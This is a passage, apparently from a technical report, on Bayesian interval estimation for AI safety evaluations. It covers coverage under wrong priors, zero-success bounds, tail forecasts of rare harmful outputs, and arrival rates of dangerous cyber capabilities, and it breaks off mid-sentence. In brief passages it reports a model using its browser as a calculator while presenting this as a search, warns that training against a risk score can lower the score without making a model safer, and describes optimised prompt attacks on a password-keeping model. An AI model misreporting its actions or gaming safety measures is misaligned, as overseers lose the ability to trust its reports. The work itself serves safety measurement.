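The flat-prior interval held its nominal level at all four sizes. A matched prior guarantees this, so the result mainly confirms that the simulation works. The Wilson interval did about as well without any prior, which is more informative. It contains every rate θ that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed fraction, with the standard error calculated from θ itself. For 3 successes in 10, the Wilson interval runs from 11% to 60%, almost the same as the flat-prior interval, while the CLT interval runs from 2% to 58% (own calculations).

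Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran separate simulations on synthetic data and real benchmark outputs. The results also favour the Wilson interval for a single pass rate, and bootstrap intervals were overconfident in nearly every setting with fewer than 100 observations. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 observations, so it would report none for a cyber-range test with a dozen attempts.

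### Clustered questions and comparisons of two models

Many benchmarks ask several questions about the same text or task, so their results are correlated. Bowyer and colleagues simulated this by giving each task its own success probability, drawn from Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ)), where θ is the overall rate and a small d means that tasks differ widely. At d = 1, results on two questions from the same task have a correlation of 0.5. A hundred questions spread evenly over ten tasks give about as much information about θ as 18 independent ones (own calculation).

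Methods that treated the questions as independent did poorly. The CLT interval with clustered standard errors, a common correction, also did poorly when there was little data. Only the Bayesian interval whose model included the clusters had the right coverage across sample sizes. However, its analysis assumed the same Gamma(1, 1) distribution for d that the simulation drew d from, an advantage a real evaluator would lack.

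Bowyer and colleagues also compared two models tested on separate sets of questions. CLT intervals for the difference between their success rates again had coverage far below nominal at small N. For the odds ratio, they used the standard interval from Fisher's exact test, which guarantees coverage but was often too wide to be useful. At N = 3, it was infinitely wide in 43.5% of cases. Bayesian intervals from two flat priors had close to nominal coverage for both measures.

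When two models answer the same questions, an analyst can use the pairing to get a narrower interval. Bowyer and colleagues found that all the non-Bayesian paired methods they tried had coverage well below the nominal level at small N. But Arawjo tested more non-Bayesian methods and found that one of them, an adjusted CLT interval proposed by Bonett and Price, had better worst-case coverage than the Bayesian paired method and ran much faster. The Bayesian method deteriorated beyond about 125 questions.

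A likely cause is the computation rather than the prior. The Bayesian method draws 10,000 candidate values from the prior and weights each by how well it fits the data. As data accumulate, fewer candidates fit well enough to receive much weight.

### A vague prior and a concentrated truth

Bowyer and colleagues then tested a wrong prior by keeping the analyst's flat prior while drawing the true rates from Beta(10, 10), Beta(100, 20) or Beta(20, 100), which concentrate around 50%, 83% and 17%. The mismatch mainly made the Bayesian intervals too wide, a problem they report "resolves fairly quickly" with more data. Under the same three distributions, the coverage of the clustered Bayesian intervals stayed near the nominal level. In the two-model comparisons, Bayesian coverage was generally no lower than that of CLT intervals, though CLT intervals are a weak standard for comparison.

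They also fixed the true rate at 50%, 80% or 95%, with 3,000 data sets for each, and described the behaviour as much the same. But exact calculation shows that the flat-prior interval contains the true rate too often when that rate is 50% (100% of the time at N = 3, 98% at N = 10 and 96% at N = 30) and too rarely when it is 95% (86%, 91% and 94%; own calculations). At a true rate of 95%, every interval that misses at N = 3 or N = 10 lies entirely below the true rate, so it understates what a very capable model can do.

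These errors are small because the flat prior has a prior sample size of only 2. It has a sixth of the weight in the posterior mean after ten attempts and about a fiftieth after a hundred. Bowyer and colleagues chose it so that the benchmark results, rather than strong prior beliefs, would determine the error bars. Their tests therefore support using a vague prior when true rates are concentrated, but they did not test what happens when the analyst is confident and wrong.

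### A confident prior in the wrong place

For the reverse case, using the same distributions, suppose the analyst's prior is Beta(20, 100), which has a mean of 17% and a prior sample size of 120. An evaluator could arrive at this prior by counting an earlier model's 20 successes in 120 attempts at full weight for the new model. Suppose also that the new model's true success rate is 50% or, in a milder case, 30%.

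No simulation is needed here, because adding up binomial probabilities gives the exact coverage.

| Attempts N | True rate 50%, flat prior | True rate 50%, Beta(20, 100) | True rate 30%, flat prior | True rate 30%, Beta(20, 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98% | 0% | 92% | under 0.1% |
| 30 | 96% | 0% | 93% | 2% |
| 100 | 94% | under 0.1% | 95% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 32% | 95% | 82% |

(Own calculations: exact coverage of 95% equal-tailed intervals, assuming independent attempts with one constant success probability.)

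With ten attempts, every possible interval from the confident prior contains 17% and none contains 50%. Even ten successes give an interval from about 16% to 31%. With 100 attempts, a typical result of 50 successes gives an interval from 26% to 38%. The interval reaches 50% only if the model succeeds at least 76 times, which has a probability of about one in 11 million.

When the true rate is 50%, coverage reaches only 32% after a thousand attempts. Under the repair rule from the normal model, 94% coverage would take roughly 72,000 attempts at a true rate of 50% and 13,000 at a true rate of 30% (own calculation).

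The 50% case is extreme, since the true rate lies almost ten prior standard deviations from the prior mean, compared with about four at 30%. Smaller errors in the prior reduce coverage much less. *Interval Estimation for Messy Observational Data* (2010) moved the generating distribution by one prior standard deviation in several directions and found only a very mild loss of average coverage.

Simulations in other fields have also tested confident priors. *trialr* (2019), a paper on software for Bayesian clinical trials, reports 1,000 simulated trials analysed with informative and with diffuse priors. The 95% intervals for the probability of success contained the true value 71.7% of the time under the informative priors and 92.7% under the diffuse ones. The informative priors also produced narrower intervals, so a reader who chose the more precise analysis would have chosen the one with lower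 coverage.

*Improved Multiple Confidence Intervals via Thresholding Informed by Prior Information* (2019) examined sets of intervals that must all contain their true values at once. When the true values came from a logistic distribution, both kinds of Bayesian interval in the comparison fell below nominal coverage at almost every prior setting. Only one kind ever reached nominal coverage, and only when the prior mean was about right and the prior standard deviation was large.

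### How strong an AI-derived prior can be

An evaluator can also build a prior from the output of an AI system. *AI-Powered Bayesian Inference* (O'Hagan and Ročková, 2025) tests how much weight such a prior can have before its intervals lose their coverage. The paper's main example is about galaxies, but the set-up resembles an evaluation in which people grade a few model outputs and an automated grader labels the rest.

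The task was to estimate the share of galaxies that have spiral arms. Volunteers had labelled 16,743 galaxy images, and the share of spirals among them, about 26%, served as the true rate. The analysis used 1,000 of these human labels and a computer vision model's labels for the other images.

O'Hagan and Ročková turned the vision model's labels into a Dirichlet process prior, which is a prior over whole distributions rather than over a single rate. The labels provide the best guess at the distribution, and a concentration α sets how much weight that guess gets. The concentration works like the prior sample size n0, regardless of how many images the vision model has labelled. At α = 200 and with 1,000 human labels, the model's labels have one sixth of the weight in the posterior.

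The 90% credible intervals stayed calibrated up to a concentration of about 200. Above that, the vision model's systematic error shifted the intervals too far from the true share. About 15,000 machine labels could therefore safely be given no more weight than about 200 human labels.

O'Hagan and Ročková could find this limit only because they knew the true share. They also tried two ways of choosing α without it, and both gave much higher values. Matching the interval's width to that of prediction-powered inference, which uses human labels to correct the bias of machine labels, gave 753. Estimating coverage from bootstrap resamples of the 1,000 human labels gave 783. This second method checks the interval against the mean of a resampled data set instead of the true share, so it probably misses part of the sampling error in the human labels.

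As a rough estimate under the normal model, if 200 is the correct limit, the vision model's share of spirals is off by about three percentage points, and a 90% interval at α = 753 would have coverage of about 70% (own calculation). The limit itself is approximate. O'Hagan and Ročková caution that coverage estimates in their wider set of experiments may be inaccurate where they ran only ten repetitions, as they did in a rerun of the galaxy task.

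The safe concentration depends on the quality of the AI system and the amount of real data, so 200 is not a general limit. In a second example, which measured prediction accuracy rather than coverage, the language model GPT-4o guessed skin diseases from patients' symptoms and was right about 60% of the time. A classifier trained on 58 real diagnoses was most accurate at α = 1, and concentrations above 10 made it less accurate than it was with no AI prior.

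### Testing coverage for a planned evaluation

An evaluator can calculate coverage exactly before collecting any data. For a planned number of independent pass-or-fail attempts, this takes a few minutes in a spreadsheet with functions for Beta quantiles and binomial probabilities.

1. Fix the number of attempts N, the prior Beta(a, b) and the type of interval, such as 95% equal-tailed.
2. For every possible number of successes s from 0 to N, compute the interval from the posterior Beta(a + s, b + N − s).
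3. List the true rates to test. Include rates that the prior makes unlikely, and any rate at which a decision would change.
4. For each true rate, add up the binomial probabilities of all s whose interval contains it. The sum is the coverage at that rate. Total the misses above and below separately.
5. Repeat with a flat prior, and with the planned prior at half and at double its prior sample size.

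With 12 attempts and the sceptical Beta(1, 19) prior, coverage is 99.8% if the true rate is 5%, but 73% at 20%, 28% at 30% and 2% at 50%. The flat prior gives 88%, 98%, 95% and 96% at the same four rates (own calculations). The sceptical prior is therefore too strong for 12 attempts if an evaluator thinks a true rate of 30% is at all plausible, though how much weight to give the prior instead is a separate decision.

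Measuring coverage for clustered questions and other complicated designs requires simulation. Each repetition draws a true rate, generates a data set from it, and computes the interval. With 2,000 repetitions, a measured coverage near 95% has a standard error of about half a percentage point. In at least some runs, the true rates should come from a distribution that differs from the analyst's prior, because average coverage will be nominal for any prior when the two match. *Simultaneous Inference for Multiple Proportions* (2019) separates these distributions and reports coverage for an analyst with the correct prior and for one with a vague prior. An evaluator should also simulate an analyst whose prior is confident and wrong.

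Where a large set of real labels exists, it can replace the artificial data. In *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference*, Hofer, Maynez and colleagues (2024) treated the average of all the human labels in a data set as the true value. They drew 300 labels in each of 1,000 trials and counted how often the resulting intervals contained that value. Most of their methods, which use weak priors, had coverage of at least 95%. The exceptions used the same 300 labels to look for the best way to divide up the data, and had coverage between 86% and 92%.

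This kind of test can overstate how often intervals cover the true value. Two of the data sets had only 1,000 human labels, so each sample of 300 contained almost a third of the labels used to calculate that value. An interval with a real coverage of 95% would then appear to have a coverage of about 98% (own calculation). Drawing each sample with replacement removes this effect.

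## Rare events and tests with no observed success

Many tests of dangerous capabilities end without a success. Evaluators choose tasks near or beyond the limit of what current models can do, safety training makes a harmful answer unlikely on any one attempt, and slow tasks limit the number of attempts. Before Claude Mythos Preview, no model that AISI tested on its 32-step range completed it.

A run of failures makes high success rates implausible but hardly separates low ones from each other. If a model succeeds with probability θ, the chance of no success in n independent attempts is (1 − θ)ⁿ. A model that succeeds 20% of the time fails all 12 attempts in 7% of 12-attempt tests, and one that succeeds 5% of the time does so in 54% of them (own calculation). Among low rates, the posterior therefore depends mostly on the prior.

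### The upper bound after zero successes

With a Beta(1, b) prior and no success in n attempts, the posterior is Beta(1, b + n). The posterior probability that the rate is above x is then (1 − x)^(n + b). Setting this to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound:

x = 1 − 0.05^(1/(n + b)).

The bound depends only on n + b, so an analyst who sets b at 1,000 and runs no tests gets the same bound as one who starts with a flat prior and observes 999 failures.

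The frequentist bound is the success rate at which zero successes in n attempts would have a 5% probability. Solving (1 − θ)ⁿ = 0.05 gives the same formula with b = 0. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 100 attempts, the rule gives 3%, the exact frequentist bound is 2.95%, and the flat prior (b = 1) gives 2.92%.

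Engineers who certify safety-critical software use the same likelihood, because they typically require many runs without a failure. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) combines it with worst-case priors and allows for doubt about whether the runs are independent.

Jeffreys' prior, Beta(½, ½), puts more probability near zero than the flat prior does. After zero successes in n attempts, its upper bound is about 1.9/n, or 1.9% for 100 attempts, which is a third lower than the flat-prior bound.

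Jeffreys' prior has stronger theoretical support than the flat prior for upper bounds in large samples, but that support does not extend to tests with almost no successes. If the true rate is just above 1.9%, a test of 100 attempts produces no successes about 15% of the time. The Jeffreys upper bound then falls below the true rate, so its coverage at that rate is about 85%. The flat prior's coverage stays above 94.7% at every true rate up to 5% (own calculations). The flat prior is therefore the safer default when an evaluator expects no successes.

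*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) uses Jeffreys' prior so that ratios between rates can be computed even when a count is zero. It estimates the rate from K cases in N conversations as the posterior mean, (K + ½)/(N + 1). For no cases in 100,000 conversations, this gives 0.5 per 100,000. The 95% upper bound from the same posterior is nearly four times as high (own calculation).

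### No success in a hundred trials

The table compares four priors for a test of 100 attempts with no successes. Beta(1, 99) has a mean of 1% and a prior sample size of 100, equal to the number of attempts. Beta(1, 999) has a mean of 0.1% and a prior sample size of 1,000.

| Prior | Upper bound before any attempt | Upper bound after 0 in 100 | Prior probability of 0 in 100 | Coverage if the true rate is 2% |
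|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), flat | 95% | 2.9% | 1% | 100% |
| Beta(½, ½), Jeffreys | 99.4% | 1.9% | 6% | 87% |
| Beta(1, 99) | 3.0% | 1.5% | 50% | 87% |
| Beta(1, 999) | 0.30% | 0.27% | 91% | practically 0% |

(Own calculations, assuming independent attempts with one constant rate. Coverage counts all possible results, not only zero.)

With the Beta(1, 999) prior, 100 attempts with no success lower the upper bound only from 0.30% to 0.27%. Someone who reads "no success in 100 attempts, upper bound 0.27%" may well think the attempts established the bound, when it comes almost entirely from the prior.

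Suppose the true rate is 2%. The model then has a 13% chance of no successes in 100 attempts. Under the flat prior, the bound is above 2% even with no successes, so it always covers the true rate. Under Beta(1, 99), the bound falls below 2% only when there are no successes, so coverage is 87%. Under Beta(1, 999), the bound reaches 2% only if the model succeeds at least 15 times, which has a probability of about two in a billion. The most likely result is two successes, which gives a bound of 0.57%.

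Credible intervals from Jeffreys' prior and Beta(1, 99) both have 87% coverage when the true rate is 2%, but when it is 5%, coverage is 96% with Jeffreys' prior and 56% with Beta(1, 99) (own calculations). An evaluator who checks coverage at only one true rate can easily miss this difference.

The Beta(1, 999) bound takes a lot of data to correct. At a true rate of 2%, its coverage is about 2% after 1,000 attempts and 62% after 10,000. Coverage first returns to 90% at about 137,000 attempts and stays above 90% from about 152,000 (own calculations). That is roughly 150 times the prior sample size, because the error of an upper bound shrinks only as 1/√n.

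A result of zero successes also doesn't reveal that the prior is wrong. Beta(1, 999) implies a 91% chance of no success in 100 attempts, so an analyst who holds that prior and sees no success will probably take the result as confirmation. Two or more successes would be a clear sign that the prior is wrong, since it gives them a probability of only 0.8% (own calculation).

### Why coverage jumps

A test of 100 attempts has only 101 possible success counts, and so only 101 possible upper bounds. When the true rate rises past one of those bounds, the intervals for all data sets with that count stop containing the true rate at once.

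With the Beta(1, 99) prior, the bound for zero successes is 1.49%. Coverage is 100% at true rates just below that value and 78% just above it. Coverage then rises with the true rate, because zero successes become less likely, and reaches 91% just below 2.36%, the bound for one success. Just above that bound, it drops to 69%.

More data can cause the same kind of drop in coverage. At a true rate of 2%, the Beta(1, 99) bound after 49 failures is still slightly above 2%, so coverage is 100%. A fiftieth attempt moves the bound for zero successes just below 2%, and coverage falls to 64% (own calculations), even though the evidence is no weaker and the estimate has barely changed. An evaluator who checks the coverage of a planned test should therefore also try slightly different numbers of attempts.

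### From a hundred attempts to millions of queries

A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 queries has a 1% chance of appearing in a test of 100 queries. In a million queries it occurs 100 times on average, and the chance that it never occurs is negligible. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that events developers never observe are likely to become prominent in deployment.

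The bounds from the hundred attempts give little reassurance at scale, because over a million similar queries 2.9% allows up to 29,000 dangerous outputs, and even 0.27% allows up to 2,700. To support a bound of one in 10,000 with a flat prior, an evaluator needs about 30,000 attempts without a success. Using the Beta(1, 999) prior reduces that number by only 998 (own calculations).

Developers can run much larger tests on ordinary conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that takes past ChatGPT conversations, removes the last reply and generates a new one with the unreleased model. The studies covered about 1.3 million conversations, but OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

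A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. If it doesn't appear, the rule of three gives an upper bound of three in a million, 30 times the actual rate (own calculations).

Williams and colleagues, who report the same project in detail, predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new type of misaligned behaviour at a rate of about 0.003% or more. The rule of three gives the same figure for 100,000 conversations with no observed case. Their audit after release found no new type.

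The project also greatly underestimated the rate of a known behaviour, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the observed rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the real service, which a bound computed from simulated conversations does not account for.

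### Forecasting from the queries that come closest

A pass-or-fail record treats all failed queries alike. One query may have a one-in-a-hundred chance of producing a dangerous answer and another a one-in-a-billion chance, but a single sample from each will usually show two refusals. Jones and colleagues use this hidden difference to forecast behaviour that the evaluation never produced. Their method has five steps:

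1. Draw m evaluation queries from the same source as the expected deployment queries, and estimate each query's elicitation probability p. This can be the model's computed probability of one specific harmful sentence, or the share of harmful answers in repeated samples.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p and spreads out the very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and pair each with the share of queries that score at least that high, such as about one in 1,000 for the top score in a set of 1,000.
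4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where S is that share and a is negative.
5. Extend the line to a share of one in n. The score there is −(log n + b)/a, and converting it back to a probability gives the forecast for the worst of n deployment queries.

On this line, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p by the same factor, where p is the highest elicitation probability among them. Suppose that one evaluation query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000. The factor is then two thirds, and the forecast for p is 0.2% among 10,000 queries, 1.7% among 100,000 and 6.5% among a million (own illustration).

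The same line can forecast how many queries will exceed a chosen elicitation probability. Combined with the evaluation data, it also gives the aggregate risk of at least one dangerous output.

Jones and colleagues tested the tail method on requests for help with 19 chemical and biological topics. For each topic they generated 100,000 queries, used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, and compared the forecast with the actual value. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. With 1,000 evaluation queries, the tail method's error fell to between 1.2 and 1.5.

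The tail forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. If that share and the average error describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.4 orders of magnitude on average (own calculation). A typical forecast was much more accurate than the average error suggests, but some were too inaccurate to be useful. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

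Forecasts of aggregate risk that extrapolated from 1,000 queries to as many as 500,000 had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude. Errors were much smaller when Jones and colleagues measured elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling from Claude 3.5 Haiku, in tests that extended to at most 10,000 queries. Forecasts for the worst query were then off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 when assuming that no query in deployment would be worse than the worst in the evaluation.

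### The tail assumption in place of a prior

No evaluation query has a score in the range that the forecast covers, so the forecast depends on the assumption that log S remains linear in the score far beyond the data. This assumption takes the place of a prior because it determines the values of S in that range, which the observations cannot do.

Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives the assumption some support. Under fairly general conditions, the largest value in a big sample follows one of three types of distribution. A straight line is consistent with one of these, the Gumbel distribution. Jones and colleagues justify choosing the Gumbel by analogy with the scaling laws of model training, in which a model's loss falls predictably as computing power grows. The analogy is suggestive, but it doesn't prove that a particular model's scores behave this way.

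The method also produces a point estimate without an interval, and Jones and colleagues leave uncertainty estimates to future work. There is no nominal coverage to test, so we can judge the method's reliability only from its past errors.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on a harder case, using real user prompts that a public data set marks as toxic. They defined the elicitation probability as the chance that a reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the worst case for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low for a set only eight times larger.

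Their analysis splits the forecast error into three parts. The first is noise, which tends to make the forecast too high when there are ten fitted points. This fits Jones and colleagues' finding that only a third of their forecasts were too low. The second part comes from curvature. The forecast is too low if high scores become rare more slowly than the line implies, and too high if they become rare faster.

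The third part arises when deployment contains a rare kind of query that the evaluation set lacks. The line then describes only the common queries, and the forecast can be far too low. Schwarzer and Niekum tested this case with a model that had to keep a password secret, where 0.32% of the prompts were optimised attacks. An evaluation set of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 prompts has a 94% chance of containing at least one (own calculation).

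The zero-success problem also arises when an evaluation contains no queries of a certain kind. A kind of attack absent from a thousand evaluation queries could still make up 0.3% of traffic. The first tests may have gone better because Jones and colleagues generated all the queries on a topic from the same instructions, which probably made their evaluation and deployment sets more alike than an evaluation set and real users' queries would be.

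Schwarzer and Niekum address this by changing the model instead of the forecast. They fine-tune the model until the line predicts its worst scores. This cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 in the password experiment, and a gentler version cut it by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic prompts. They warn that training a model against a risk score may lower the score without making the model safer, and they have tried the method only on models of up to 8 billion parameters.

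### Better measurements of small probabilities

Other work from 2026 improves the inputs to such forecasts. Angell and colleagues estimate the probability that a model gives any harmful answer to a query, whereas Jones and colleagues mostly used the probability of one fixed sentence as a stand-in. Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers common, sample from the altered model, and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it compared with the altered one. This technique, importance sampling, can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. At that probability, 500 direct samples from the original model would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time (own calculation).

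Angell and colleagues then used these estimates to predict the worst case among unseen queries, and the predictions were close. However, they randomly assigned 30% of 7,725 paraphrases of 309 questions to evaluation and the other 70% to deployment. The deployment set was little more than twice as large as the evaluation set, and almost every question had paraphrases in both, so the test provides little evidence about extrapolation to new kinds of query. Wording alone can have a large effect. An ordinary rewrite of one question raised the model Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer from five in a trillion to 0.15%.

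*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes another estimator for individual rare events and suggests using its results as inputs to Jones and colleagues' forecast.

Importance sampling as Angell and colleagues use it requires access to the model's weights. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only prompts and replies. It calculates a small probability as a product of larger ones. If 10% of prompts pass a first level of severity, 10% of those pass a second, and 10% of those pass a third, the probability of reaching the third level is one in 1,000. At each level, the method generates new prompts near those that passed the previous level, so the evaluator does not have to wait for a one-in-1,000 event to occur by chance.

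Eshra and colleagues applied this to excessively long and repetitive replies, with as few as 200 evaluations per estimate. The estimates apply to prompts that the method constructs from another model's vocabulary, and they varied widely with the choice of that model. Eshra and colleagues therefore present them as a common measure for comparing models, not as estimates of how often the behaviour will occur in deployment.

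## Arrival rates of new dangerous capabilities

Evaluators estimate the rate at which new dangerous capabilities appear from the first time a model crosses each capability threshold. These crossings accumulate only as developers build stronger models, so evaluators can't collect more data by running more attempts, as they can when estimating a success probability. A wrong prior therefore distorts the estimate for much longer.

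### What counts as one event

An arrival rate is the number of events divided by the exposure, which is the amount of time or activity in which events could have happened. The evaluator has to define both events and exposure, and different definitions can make the rate several times higher or lower.

A model can reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber capability by finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the lower High level. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that OpenAI places both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra at Critical, so this threshold gives one event in 2026. AISI's cyber ranges give at least three for the same year, because models completed The Last Ones, Zero Energy and Cooling Tower. A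 newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

The number of events also depends on the success rate that counts as a crossing. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on security challenges of four difficulties. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, and neither model solved an elite one. If a crossing means 25% success on a tier, this release produced three events. At 50% it produced one, and if a single success is enough it produced none.

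The spacing of thresholds also affects the rate. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long human experts need. Suppose the horizon doubles every 4.7 months. If thresholds are set at each doubling, the horizon crosses them at a steady 2.6 a year. If they are set one hour apart, it crosses one threshold as it grows from one hour to two and eight as it grows from eight hours to sixteen, although each doubling takes the same 4.7 months (own calculation).

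The definition should also specify the test budget and which models count. No tested model solved The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, so an evaluator with a lower cap would have recorded no event. A new checkpoint solved Cooling Tower without a new release. According to Inc. Russia's report on a letter from AISI to the British prime minister, companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release and may never release some of them. A count based on public releases dates threshold crossings by such checkpoints and models too late or omits them.

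Exposure can be measured in years, releases or computing power. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes research on more than 30 frontier systems over two years. At that pace, one event a year is about one per 15 systems. If developers release twice as many systems a year and the rate per system stays the same, the yearly rate doubles.

Measuring exposure in compute makes a larger difference. If the compute used for training doubles every year, a decade uses 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 units, and the following year alone uses 1,024. One event in the past decade then implies 0.1 expected events next year if exposure is measured in time, and about one if it is measured in compute (own illustration).

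### One event a decade against one a year

Suppose an analyst holds a Gamma(1, 10) prior on the yearly rate of events, which is worth ten years of observation with one event. The true rate is one event a year. The prior gives a probability of only about 1 in 22,000 to a rate at least that high.

After c events in t years, the posterior for the rate is Gamma(1 + c, 10 + t). As in the binomial case, coverage is the total probability of the counts whose intervals contain the true rate. If the true rate is one event per year, the probability of c events in two years is e⁻²·2ᶜ/c!.

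| Events in two years | Probability at the true rate | Posterior | 95% credible interval, events per year | Contains 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.5% | Gamma(1, 12) | 0.002 to 0.31 | No |
| 1 | 27.1% | Gamma(2, 12) | 0.02 to 0.46 | No |
| 2 | 27.1% | Gamma(3, 12) | 0.05 to 0.60 | No |
| 3 | 18.0% | Gamma(4, 12) | 0.09 to 0.73 | No |
| 4 | 9.0% | Gamma(5, 12) | 0.14 to 0.85 | No |
| 5 | 3.6% | Gamma(6, 12) | 0.18 to 0.97 | No |
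| 6 | 1.2% | Gamma(7, 12) | 0.23 to 1.09 | Yes |
| 7 or more | 0.5% | Gamma(8, 12) for 7 | 0.29 to 1.20 for 7 | Yes |

(Own calculations, assuming independent events at a constant rate.)

After two years, the interval contains the true rate only about 2% of the time, because that requires three times as many events as the true rate implies on average.

After ten years, the interval contains the true rate of one event per year only if the analyst has seen at least 12 events, so coverage is 30%. Ten events, the average result, give an interval from 0.27 to 0.92 events per year, which misses the true rate. Coverage rises to 53% after 20 years, 78% after 50 and 85% after 100, and takes about a thousand years to reach 94% (own calculations).

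For any Gamma(1, β) prior, the upper end of the interval reaches a rate λ only if a Poisson count with mean (β + t)λ has at least a 2.5% chance of being c or lower. In the example, this amounts to checking whether the number of events observed in two years would be a plausible total for twelve.

Data can show that a prior is wrong long before updating corrects the estimate. Under the Gamma(1, 10) prior, the probability of two or more events in two years is 2.8%, and the probability of ten or more in ten years is about 0.1%. AISI's three range completions in one year would have a probability below 0.1% (own calculations). An analyst who sees such a record should question the prior. If the analyst only updates it, three events in a year give a credible interval that still ends at 0.80 events a year, well below the observed rate.

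A weak prior avoids the problem but leaves a wide interval. Jeffreys' prior for a Poisson rate is equivalent to adding half an event to the data without adding any observation time. If the true rate is one event a year, the resulting interval contains it 98% of the time after two years of data and 94% after ten. Two events in two years give an interval from 0.2 to 3.2 events a year (own calculations), which includes both slow and rapid arrival of new capabilities.

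Benchmarks correct a similar error in the prior far faster, because evaluators can run attempts in parallel and collect hundreds in a day. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, each model made five attempts at each of 70 short cyber tasks, or 350 in total. Suppose the prior is Beta(1, 9), equivalent to one success in ten attempts, and the true success probability is 50%. Coverage is 93% after 350 independent attempts. If repeated attempts at a task always had the same outcome, leaving only 70 independent results, coverage would still be 86% (own calculations).

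### When the rate itself changes

The thousand-year calculation made it easier for the data to correct the prior, because it kept the true rate at one event a year throughout. The argument that data correct a wrong prior holds only if the observations are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. An analyst who treats years as exchangeable would draw the same conclusion from six events in the first two years of a decade as from six in the last two.

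Suppose the true rate is 0.25 events a year for eight years and then two a year for the next two. An analyst who pools the decade expects about six events. Even with Jeffreys' prior, six events give a credible interval from 0.25 to 1.24 a year, and intervals calculated this way contain the current rate only 2% of the time (own calculation). Almost all of this error comes from treating old events as evidence about the present, rather than from the prior.

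A longer record can make the problem worse. If the rate doubles every year, the average over the last ten years is 20% of the latest year's rate, and the average over the last twenty is 10% (own calculation). The posterior still narrows, because it is based on more events.

Estimates of success probability have the same weakness when a developer replaces a model. Mathur reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on AISI's Zero Energy range, and that GPT-6 Astra then succeeded in all 11 runs that went to completion. Suppose Sol had failed 12 times, and an analyst with a flat prior assumed that Astra had the same success rate. The analyst would have given 11 successes in 11 runs a probability of about one in 2.5 million (own calculation). Another thousand failures by Sol would have made this forecast worse, even though Sol's failures were good evidence about Sol. The weight of the prior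 should reflect how much one model's results tell us about another.

### AISI's revised doubling time

AISI has tried to measure the change directly. It gives each task in its suite of short cyber exercises a completion time for a human expert, estimates the time horizon at which each model succeeds 80% of the time, and fits an exponential curve to the strongest models.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon doubled every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. AISI reported in May that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had "substantially exceeded both" trends. The horizon grows by a factor of 2.8 in a year if it doubles every 8 months, and by a factor of 5.9 if it doubles every 4.7 months (own calculation).

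AISI checked how much the February estimate depended on any one model by leaving out one model at a time. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. That range excludes the estimate made three months earlier, and the check gave no indication of the two models that followed. The check assumes constant exponential growth, so it cannot show how fast growth will be once that assumption fails.

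The size of the latest jump is uncertain because the suite had too few hard tasks. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. With so few failures, the data put almost no upper limit on the time horizon. AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

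The token cap also affects the measured trend. Newer models gain more from extra compute, so a fixed cap understates their capability more than that of older models. In a summary of its later work on compute budgets, AISI says that raising the caps changes "how fast the frontier appears to move".

As of late October 2026, AISI had not published a post devoted to a newer doubling time. The December results point in the same direction as the May ones, though they come from a range and do not yield a time horizon. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*, the institute said it had no evidence that the acceleration would slow. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports that progress had exceeded AISI's forecasts even though the institute kept raising them during the year.

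### Discounting old data

An analyst who expects the rate to change can give older data less weight. Before adding each year's count c, the analyst multiplies both parameters of the Gamma distribution by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1:

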